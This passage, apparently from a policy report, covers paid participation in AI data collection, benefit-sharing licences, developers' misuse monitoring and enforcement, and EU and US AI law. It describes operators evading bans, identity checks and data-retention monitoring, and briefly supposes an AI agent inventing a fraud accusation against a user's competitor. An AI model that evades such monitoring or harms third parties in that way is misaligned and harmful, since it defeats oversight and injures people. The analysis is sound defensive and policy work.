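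The better reply is to pay people. Azime and colleagues paid more than the average daily wage in each country. Tattle paid 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the industry rate in India, and offered counselling. It later shared out the leftover budget, which added about $10.50 per workshop. Tattle's proposal won funding only as a pilot, and the organisation came to expect funders to find its approach too expensive for larger datasets. Yet if all 23 people had attended all six workshops, their pay would have come to about $4,200, or roughly two dollars for each of the 2,000 planned prompts. Staff time and counselling would add to that, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a large model.

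Paying contributors doesn't determine who makes the decisions. *Power to the People?* (2022) quotes a 1968 French poster that conjugates "participate" and ends with "they profit". *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier work that distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. In participation as justice, communities help decide whether to build the model at all. None of the projects described here gave contributors that power over a commercial model.

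Tattle tried to involve contributors in governing its datasets and found that many didn't want to be. Most thought the project's leaders should decide whether to license the data to social media companies. Some journalists in the network had faced physical violence and didn't consider online abuse their most urgent problem. One contributor pressed for more control. Another thought it unfair that platforms might get the data free but said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option". Governing a dataset takes time, and people who already have too little may reasonably decline. Tattle has not yet found a model of collective governance that works.

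### Licences that return some of the value

Under a standard open licence, a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company get a dataset on the same terms, but the company has far more computing power and can bring a product to market first. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, responded to this problem with its Kaitiakitanga licence, which treats holders of language data as guardians and requires benefits to return to the community. Okorie and Omino (2025) make a similar case in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* for the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which they helped to create.

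NOODL lets people in developing countries use a dataset freely if they credit its source and share adaptations on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's owners specify, such as money, training or access to computers. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, notes that the licence has no general restriction on commercial use. It also separates the two groups crudely. "Developing" means any country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income, so a large technology company in India would get the free terms.

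The first dataset to use NOODL contains speech in Dholuo, which about five million people speak in Kenya. People who helped create the dataset chose the licence in a series of workshops. *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, also uses the licence. Tarkowski found little other use of it by April 2026 and considers it an open question whether communities can enforce the benefit-sharing. A community would first have to discover that a company had trained on its data, which is difficult when the company keeps its training data secret.

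*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Esethu licence with a small isiXhosa speech dataset. The dataset is free to use for research, and African organisations can also use it commercially for free. Other companies pay a fee, which must go towards creating more data in the same language. Rajab and colleagues project that this could expand a dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 in a year, but that is hard to reconcile with their stated assumptions. Monthly revenue starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% a quarter, which adds up to about 16% of that cost over the year. At the original cost per hour, that would pay for less than two more hours of speech. Faster growth would need much cheaper recording or many more customers, and they report no licensing income so far.

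Restrictive terms can also put off the users a language needs. *Swivuriso* (2025) releases a South African speech dataset under a standard open licence for the sake of openness, while acknowledging that such licences serve African communities poorly. Many funders add to the pressure to license data openly by requiring the projects they support to give up all rights in the data, according to Okorie, whom Tarkowski cites. But the lack of a suitable licence can also prevent data from being used at all. Rajab and colleagues mention a collection of more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, that its creators could not release for this reason.

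### Participation in general-purpose models

Even a project that pays its contributors well and has a good licence may have little influence on a general-purpose model. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling". A team building a tool for one clinic can find out who will use it and ask them what could go wrong. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses, so it has no fixed set of people to consult. When Anthropic polled about 1,000 Americans on rules for a model, participants could vote on principles or propose them, but their votes affected the model's behaviour only through a complicated training process. The number of languages makes broad participation harder still. Aya needed nearly 3,000 volunteers to cover 65 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

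Suresh and colleagues suggest moving participation closer to where people use a model. People who work in or depend on a field such as reproductive health could develop shared data and rules for it, and people affected by a particular product, such as a fertility chatbot, could then shape how it works. Clinicians do a version of this when they write and rate a model's replies. The paper illustrates the proposal with cases from medicine, finance and journalism, which are weaker evidence than a measured reduction in harm.

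In AfriGuard, Azime and colleagues used the data to train small filters with 270 million parameters, which detect unsafe requests about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A deployer in Accra could put such a filter in front of someone else's chatbot without asking the developer's permission or buying expensive hardware. The filter could stop a request for a phishing email in Twi, but it couldn't improve the chatbot's answer to the nurse. That would require training the chatbot further, which a deployer can do only if the developer allows it or has published the weights.

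## Operations: release, access, monitoring and incident response

A filter can stop a request for a phishing email because the request shows what the user wants, but some frauds never involve such a request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins after using up their free messages. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so only someone who could see the business behind the accounts could detect the deception.

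A developer's operations staff can sometimes get that wider view. They help decide who may use a model, watch how customers use it and cut off those who abuse it. Several entries on the 2023 influence-operations map depend on this work.

### What to fund and what to release

Managers can act before there is anything to misuse by choosing which products to fund and which research to publish. A company worried about romance fraud could decline to build a tool for running thousands of personas, or sell it only to businesses it has vetted. Honest game studios and companion app developers would then have to go without the tool or be vetted to get it.

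OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first well-known staged release of a language model. In February, OpenAI published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news and spam and to impersonate others. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

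It is hard to tell how much OpenAI achieved by delaying the release of the largest version of GPT-2. The delay may have kept a good enough model from criminals, or they may have had little use for GPT-2 at any size. OpenAI also did not fully control when such a model became available. In August 2019 two computer science graduates from Brown University released their own replica of the largest version, which cost an estimated $50,000 in computing.

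A company can stop a staged release after any stage, but it can't recall weights it has already shared, so sharing them even with a small group is risky. Bernardi and colleagues cite Meta's Llama, which leaked online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request. Developers who want to keep control therefore usually run the model on their own computers and let customers send it requests. They can then widen access in steps and narrow it again.

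### Identity checks and access tiers

An access tier gives some users abilities that others don't get. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three tiers for security work. If someone asks for code that exploits a known software flaw, the default model declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the code but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it, but only for a smaller group whose members face stronger verification and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes an expansion of the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

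Access tiers work for cybersecurity because the dangerous requests are fairly easy to recognise and a known profession has good reasons to make them. Tiers are a poor fit for fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money lost in earlier scams. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, and no company could restrict translation to vetted customers.

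Identity checks help against fraud mainly by making new accounts harder to get. According to Anthropic's misuse report, one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. This would have been harder if each account had required its own passport. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that individuals may have to show a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie. Another company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, such as during an appeal.

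Resellers weaken these checks. Anthropic found one relay that passed messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. A check on that account would at best have identified the reseller. Criminals also steal the keys that let a company's software use a model, which makes their requests appear to come from a genuine customer.

### Monitoring use

Developers look for misuse in conversations and account data. Anthropic describes using classifiers to check requests and replies, and software that summarises large numbers of conversations so that investigators can find patterns. Clues in account data include payment details or network addresses shared between accounts.

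Patterns across conversations can reveal misuse that isn't visible in a single message. The Bangladeshi operator's program always requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. A Kenyan operator repeatedly asked for exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public comment. Administrative requests can also expose an operation. Workers at a Cambodian romance scam used ChatGPT for daily reports with estimates of how much money they could take from each victim, and a few gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

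Monitoring requires the developer to keep some record of what users write. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their text. These agreements protect trade secrets and patients' records, but Anthropic found a platform for life-sciences researchers that used a zero-data-retention service to hide its content.

### Why most flags are wrong

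As with output filters for private data, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags when real cases are rare. If 1,000 of a service's 1,000,000 users are running frauds, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 950 users correctly and 9,990 wrongly.

| | Fraudsters | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
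| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that a flagged user is a fraudster is

$$P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.01\times0.999}\approx0.087$$

So about 9% of the flags are right. That figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of users who are real cases. If only 100 of the million users were fraudsters, less than 1% of the same detector's flags would be right. Developers don't know the true base rate, because they never see the cases they miss.

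Automatically banning every flagged user would shut out more than ten innocent people for each fraudster. To make even half of the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%, which would usually mean missing more fraud.

The obvious alternative is for people to review the flagged accounts. At 15 minutes per account, 10,940 flags would take about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work for one person. A service with a million users could afford that. A service with a billion users and the same rates would need more than 1,300 people working full time for a year to review each flagged account once.

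A second automatic check can shorten the list. If it catches 90% of the fraudsters who reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent users, 855 fraudsters and about 200 innocent users remain flagged. That makes 81% of the remaining flags correct, but the second check misses another 95 fraudsters. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same messages, both may wrongly flag a novelist writing about a con artist. A second check that uses payments or linked accounts is less likely to flag the novelist.

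Review also intrudes on privacy. To find the 950 fraudsters, staff would have to look into the accounts of 9,990 innocent people, some of whom will have written about an illness or a divorce. Reviewers can start with a summary and open the full conversation only if the summary supports the suspicion. The company can also limit who sees the text and delete it when the case closes.

### Warnings, restrictions and bans

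The response to a flag should depend on how strong the evidence is. A warning does little harm to an innocent user, but it also alerts a fraudster. A temporary message limit hinders someone running thousands of personas far more than it hinders most other people. A ban makes sense after an investigation, or when the automated evidence is very strong. A flagged user who is in crisis should get help instead of punishment.

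Even a seemingly mild response such as an identity check can do a lot of damage at this scale. If one in ten of the 9,990 innocent users has no suitable document or refuses to show it, the check shuts out 999 people, which is more than the number of fraudsters the detector caught.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub shows how quickly enforcement can grow. The table combines figures from Anthropic (2025), the January update (Anthropic, 2026) and the July update (Anthropic, 2026).

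| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The nearly eightfold rise in the last period isn't a reliable measure of how much misuse grew. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and a single operation can create thousands of accounts. Better detection would also raise the count.

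The last column is more worrying. Appeals succeeded more than three times as often in 2026 as in 2025, which suggests that the company was making more mistakes, correcting more of them, or both. The 42,000 overturned bans are less than 0.4% of the total, but most banned users never appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since someone with hundreds of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal. But an innocent user may also switch to another chatbot instead of appealing, so the true figure could be well above 42,000.

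Investigations of organised misuse are much rarer than bans. OpenAI (2025) had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve detection. Identifying the organisation lets investigators remove its other accounts at the same time.

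### Sharing intelligence

Operators often use several companies' products, so each company sees only part of the scheme. In the dating fraud, Claude wrote the personas' messages, another company's model gave suggested replies to the real people the studio had hired for video calls, and a third model made the profile pictures. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps evaded app store review.

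Investigations also start with tips. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI shared information about repeat offenders on its own platform. A tip from a research group that tracks Russia's Wagner network led Anthropic to a man in the Central African Republic who was using Claude to produce pro-Russian radio content.

Companies can share website addresses, fake company names and typical request formats without handing over whole conversations. They should also say how strong the evidence is. If one company passes on a mistaken flag as fact, an innocent person could lose access to several services and have to appeal to each of them.

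### Incident response and rollback

Incident response means containing harm after something goes wrong, fixing the cause and restoring normal service. In the dating case, Anthropic banned the studio's throwaway accounts and its employees' accounts. These bans don't return money to the people who bought coins. App stores, payment companies and police are better placed to find and compensate them.

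The right first step after misuse depends on who controls the account. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because the key was stolen, banning the customer it belonged to would punish a victim. The best response is to cancel the key, warn the customer and issue a new one.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model, filter or set of instructions. Suppose an update makes a chatbot much more likely to impersonate banks when asked. The developer could restore the previous version within hours while researchers look for the cause, but only if it has kept that version ready and decided who may order a rollback. A rollback may break software that customers built around the new version.

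The most extreme response is to withdraw a model altogether. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this in June after the US government declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and banned access for users outside the country. Anthropic acted because of a government order, not fraud, but the episode shows that a developer can switch off a model it hosts.

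### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these measures. People can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see their prompts, ban them or install a correction. Bernardi and colleagues also list benefits of openness, including innovation, outside scrutiny and less concentration of power, which the developer has to weigh before release.

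Other organisations still have some control, as the table shows.

| Who | What they can still do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model and remove dangerous abilities before release; publish a safer version later | Copies that people already have |
| Website that distributes weights | Require a login; take down models made for fraud | Copies on other sites or private machines |
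| Cloud company that runs the model for customers | Check identities, monitor for abuse, suspend accounts | Anyone who uses their own hardware |
| Deployer | Add filters, limit messages, ban its own users | Anyone outside its product |

These measures are most useful against people who want convenience. A small-time scammer may prefer a ready-made service to renting and maintaining a computer, but a well-funded state agency can do without the service. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system that let the state intelligence service monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not stop the surveillance.

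### Does enforcement reduce misuse or move it?

Company reports describe many operators who carried on after a ban or refusal. When Anthropic banned the life-sciences platform mentioned above, its operator regained access within days. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later reports suggested the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that the strategy behind such campaigns emphasises locally run Chinese models with public weights.

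Even when safeguards only push an operator to other models, they can keep it from using its first choice. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that Zhipu considered less protected.

Bans can reduce harm even if most of the banned users move to another model. Suppose a company bans 100 equally productive fraudsters. If 30 give up and the other 70 switch models and lose a fifth of their output, total output falls to 56% of what it was. If nobody gives up and the replacement model is just as good, output doesn't fall at all. No published figures show which case is closer to the truth for fraud or propaganda.

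The small audiences of many banned operations are weak evidence that bans work. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which attracted little visible interest. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build an audience, but the network might have failed anyway. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The posting account's popularity appeared to matter more than the use of AI.

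The most successful influence operation that OpenAI has reported seems to have needed ChatGPT least. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-step scale of reach, the first it had disrupted at that level. The group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. Losing ChatGPT would not have stopped the centre's local employees from writing. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they produced much of the centre's published research themselves, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians.

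But those internal reports helped expose the group. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an investigation of AI-written social media posts led to a fake institute, though OpenAI's models had not written the institute's website. Exposure may damage a covert operation more than losing a writing tool does, because journalists and social media companies can then act against the parts the AI company doesn't control. An operator who runs a model privately leaves the model's developer no such evidence.

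Better evidence would have to come from outside the companies, because their reports cover only the operations they found and chose to describe. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what happens after an operation goes live. It has published the web addresses of some of the French agency's fake news sites, so researchers could check whether and how much those sites kept publishing after the ban.

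## Policy and the division of responsibility

Anthropic chose how much to publish about the French agency's fake news sites, and the agency chose how much to tell its readers. A law can specify what both must disclose. Unlike NIST's voluntary profile, it can also impose a fine on a company that does nothing.

### How a rule reduces a harm

A rule reduces a harm only if someone behaves differently because of it. Lawmakers who want to limit misinformation and deceptive AI content have five main ways to bring that about:

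1. Require a measure. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) obliges companies to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, in a form that software can detect.
2. Force disclosure. The same law obliges an organisation that publishes a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake of a person, place or event, to label it so that people can see or hear that it is artificial.
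3. Make someone liable. A draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An AI agent that invented a fraud accusation against its user's competitor and posted it online might be such a case.
4. Ban a use. Another US bill would prohibit the use of AI to impersonate anyone with intent to defraud. Senators had introduced it by February 2026, according to a tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026), but it had gone no further.
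5. Strengthen people's ability to cope. The AI Act obliges companies to take measures so that their staff understand the AI they work with.

Marking and training don't need the deceiver's cooperation. Con artists won't label their own deepfakes, and a ban deters them only if they expect to get caught. The liability that the SAFE AI Act proposes would do little about deliberate propaganda, because a model that writes a false article on request has done what its user intended.

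The training duty is currently the weakest of the five. According to Steptoe's summary of the changes, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 specifies that the law doesn't require any particular level of AI literacy, though the European Commission and national governments now have to support companies' efforts. The duty also covers only staff and others who operate AI for the company, so nobody has to train the bank customers who receive fake messages in their bank's name.

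### Providers and deployers in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the Act's own definitions of the two main parties. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes, as an advertising agency does when it writes articles with Claude. A provider need not be the developer of the model. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model is probably a provider, because the chatbot is an AI system that carries the bank's name. The company that trained the model has separate duties.

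Before putting a system on the market, providers must design it to mark its output as AI-generated and to tell people from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters such as politics or health if nobody has reviewed it. They must also tell people when they use AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric traits.

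In the EU, the invented personas in dating apps like those Anthropic discovered would have to tell users that they were machines, which would ruin the business. But this duty applies only when the AI itself communicates with the person, so it would probably not cover replies that a model suggested to a studio's hired video callers.

The exception for reviewed text may be easier to abuse. An organisation doesn't have to label an article if a person holds legal responsibility for publishing it and either someone with relevant knowledge has examined its substance or an editor with authority to reject it has exercised real control. Checking the spelling doesn't count. The French agency could name an editor and claim that this person had read all 8,913 articles, and an outsider would struggle to disprove it.

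The Act's treatment of private individuals is less clear. The Commission says that someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and shares it on social media is outside the Act, unless they regularly earn money from it. The law firm William Fry reads this exception more narrowly, and says it would not cover a deepfake that criticises a local politician, since that could influence public debate. Social media companies that only pass on other people's AI content aren't deployers either, although the Commission's guidelines encourage them to preserve any marks. Anyone planning for an election would be wise to assume that many political deepfakes will reach voters without a label.

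### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act has come into effect in stages. The July amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed some of them. The table combines the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the list of bans in the Commission's *AI Act*.

| Duty | Who has it | Start | In effect on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bans, including one on harmful AI-based manipulation and deception | Providers and deployers | February 2025 | Yes |
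| Rules for general-purpose models | Companies that provide the models | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Yes |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Visible labels on deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on output | Providers | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones | Yes |
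| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 | No |

Two of these changes took effect only three days ago. Until 2 December, companies could keep selling older text generators in the EU without marking the output. Some output remains exempt, including source code and text that the system only helped edit in routine ways. A company that marks everything, including a press officer's draft that the system only tidied up, therefore does more than the law requires.

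The AI Act's new ban on sexual deepfakes applies different tests to deployers and providers, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), which quotes the law. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material. Providers break it if the system is meant for that purpose, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The maker of a general image generator can therefore violate the ban without intending any misuse, while a shop that uses the same generator for product photos does not violate it.

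Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the ban, and €15 million or 3% for failing to mark output. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for failing to mark output. A small firm that earns €2 million a year from an app for undressing people in photographs would face a fine of at most €140,000 for breaking the ban, which it might treat as a business expense. An order to take the app off the market matters more against a firm like that than the fine.

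Who enforces the rules also depends on whether the same company makes both the model and the system. If it does, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority. The bank's chatbot, built on another company's model, would normally come under a national authority. Two chatbots that run on the same model and give the same wrong answers could therefore have different regulators.

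### The code for general-purpose models

Companies that provide general-purpose models can show that they comply with their part of the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories commit to documenting their models and giving information to the AI Office, national authorities and the companies that build on the models. This helps the bank, which can't inspect the training text. Signatories also commit to copyright measures, such as publishing details of the software that collects web pages for training, so that rights holders know about it.

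The code's chapter on safety and security covers large-scale risks and includes evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office told signatories at a July meeting that this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model. The work that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their misuse reports can therefore also help meet a commitment to a regulator.

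The same meeting discussed the more troubling "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' safety policies, which allow a company to consider releasing a less safe model if competitors have already done so. The AI Office said that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedural safeguards. Even so, the clauses make a company's precautions depend partly on how careless its competitors are.

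A separate code, also voluntary, covers the marking and labelling of AI content. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the law, but it must show compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

### Three proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced models, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models.

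| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, developer liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Independent organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced; no Republican backer |
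| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised bill; no formal Republican backer |

The FRONTIER Act has lost Republican support. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original version in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte, who co-led that version, is not a formal sponsor of the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

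Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three federal proposals, but see its timetable as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most measures would start only after 18 months. The Act's liability rules also depart from a recent trend among the states. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had moved towards transparency and away from liability after the controversy over California's SB-1047. None of the federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so states could keep legislating, as California has done for chatbots.

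These proposals would probably do little about misinformation, because they target dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, and writing a false article about a polling station doesn't require such a model. If a planner working on deceptive content includes them on the map at all, they should be entered as measures against a different risk.

### Three tests for each entry on a map

Laws settle some questions about who must act, but no law covers most entries on a mitigation map. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues on AI risks distinguishes three meanings of responsibility: who can act, who should act, and whose inaction lets the harm happen. A planner can use these as tests for each entry. The table applies them to four measures against a network of AI-written fake news sites like the French agency's.

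| Measure | Who can act | Who should act | Whose inaction lets the harm happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the text as AI-written | The developer, whose software picks the words | The developer, where EU law applies | The developer |
| Label the articles visibly | The agency | The agency, where EU law applies | The agency |
| Connect the sites and accounts to one operator | The developer, web hosts and social media companies, each in part | Open to dispute | No single company |
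| Teach readers to check a source | Schools, libraries and broadcasters | Governments, which can pay for it | No single organisation |

Marking is the simple case. All three tests lead to the developer, so the planner can write down one name.

The visible label also has one name in every column, but that name belongs to the wrongdoer, an agency that sets out to deceive readers and so won't inform them. For that entry, the planner needs to add the authority that can compel the agency, and shouldn't count the label as protection until that authority has shown that it acts.

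When several organisations could each do part of the work, each can reasonably say that its contribution would have made no difference. The planner should still name one of them to lead and agree on what the others will supply. When the organisation that should act can't, it needs money or technical help before it needs a rule. For example, a town library may have a duty to teach media literacy but no staff to do it.

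### What the experts judged

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from fraud to AI systems pursuing unintended goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each one.

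Developers of general-purpose models had median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored similarly for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3 for most risks. The order was reversed for vulnerability, with users and the affected public scoring 4 or 5 for almost all risks. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Companies that supply computing power and data scored low on both measures, although everyone else's work depends on them.

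The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage of similar gravity to something like democracy. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance. If they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", five did:

- dangerous capabilities (12%)
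- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- concentration of power (11%)

False information was at 12.8% under business as usual (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%) and fell below 10% with mitigations. The interval includes 10%, so that line is a convenient but rough marker.

These numbers are better for comparing risks than for predicting events. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The survey also did not specify what the pragmatic efforts were. One expert may have imagined watermarks and another a licensing law, so the improvement can't be credited to any particular measure.

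The survey's biggest limitation for a planner is that it asked for one responsibility score that combined all three tests. A score of 5 for governments could mean that they can fix a problem, or that they ought to but can't. Saeri and colleagues also describe disagreement about responsibility as mainly a disagreement about values, which more data won't settle.

### Developers first

Most of the experts' reasons for holding developers responsible concern the developers' position in the chain. Fraudsters, propagandists and hackers can all use the same model, so a developer's safeguard can reduce several risks at once. One expert compared developers to social media companies, which are "the best point of intervention" even though individuals are responsible for the falsehoods they share. Car makers are another precedent. They must allow for the "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even when a contract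 forbids it, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The EU's test for providers of image generators follows much the same principle.

A developer that holds back a risky feature bears the loss itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Saeri and colleagues therefore doubt that voluntary action will be enough and want regulation, liability or compulsory insurance to change the incentives. They also see a danger in relying on developers and governments together, because competition could undermine both by tempting companies to cut precautions and lobby for weaker rules. On a mitigation map, this is a shared failure, and a second measure that depends on the same companies' goodwill adds less protection than it seems to.

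### Deployers, users and open models

The best argument for giving deployers more of the duty is that they know what a text is for. A developer that sees a request for a realistic news report about a flood can't easily tell whether the report is for a novel, a training exercise for emergency services or a fake news site. The Knight Institute's essay recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses, but not risks to society as a whole, which no single deployer can see. Many deployers are small businesses that could not test a model properly, so the essay suggests shared facilities to help them.

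The case against relying on developers is stronger for open models, because a developer can't supervise people who run the weights themselves. Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* presents a policy brief that objects in particular to holding developers liable for harm that others cause with their models and to requiring developers to be licensed. Both rules would fall hardest on developers who publish their models, because they would be responsible for uses they can't control. The AI Act's final compromise avoided both. The MONITOR Act would introduce a form of licensing, and the SAFE AI Act would introduce a form of liability.

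Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, proposes dividing the tasks instead. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) holds that responsibility for open models should be spread along the value chain, the series of organisations through which a model reaches users. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) developed the idea from a workshop that Partnership on AI held with GitHub. According to GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), the resulting guidance addresses those who build, adapt, host and serve models.

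Responsibility for reducing fake news might be divided as follows. The organisation that trains the model tests how readily it imitates real newspapers and publishes the results with the weights. Anyone who adapts the model by training it further repeats the test, because the changes may have removed the model's refusals. The website that hosts the weights takes down versions advertised for propaganda. The company that serves the model to the public marks the generated text and bans customers who abuse the service.

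The original developer of a downloadable model can't be solely responsible for marking its output. A watermark like Anthropic's depends on the sampling software, and someone who downloads the model can run it with software that leaves the watermark out. AI systems under open-source licences remain subject to the EU's transparency rules, as William Fry notes, but in practice the company that serves the model has to ensure that its output is marked.

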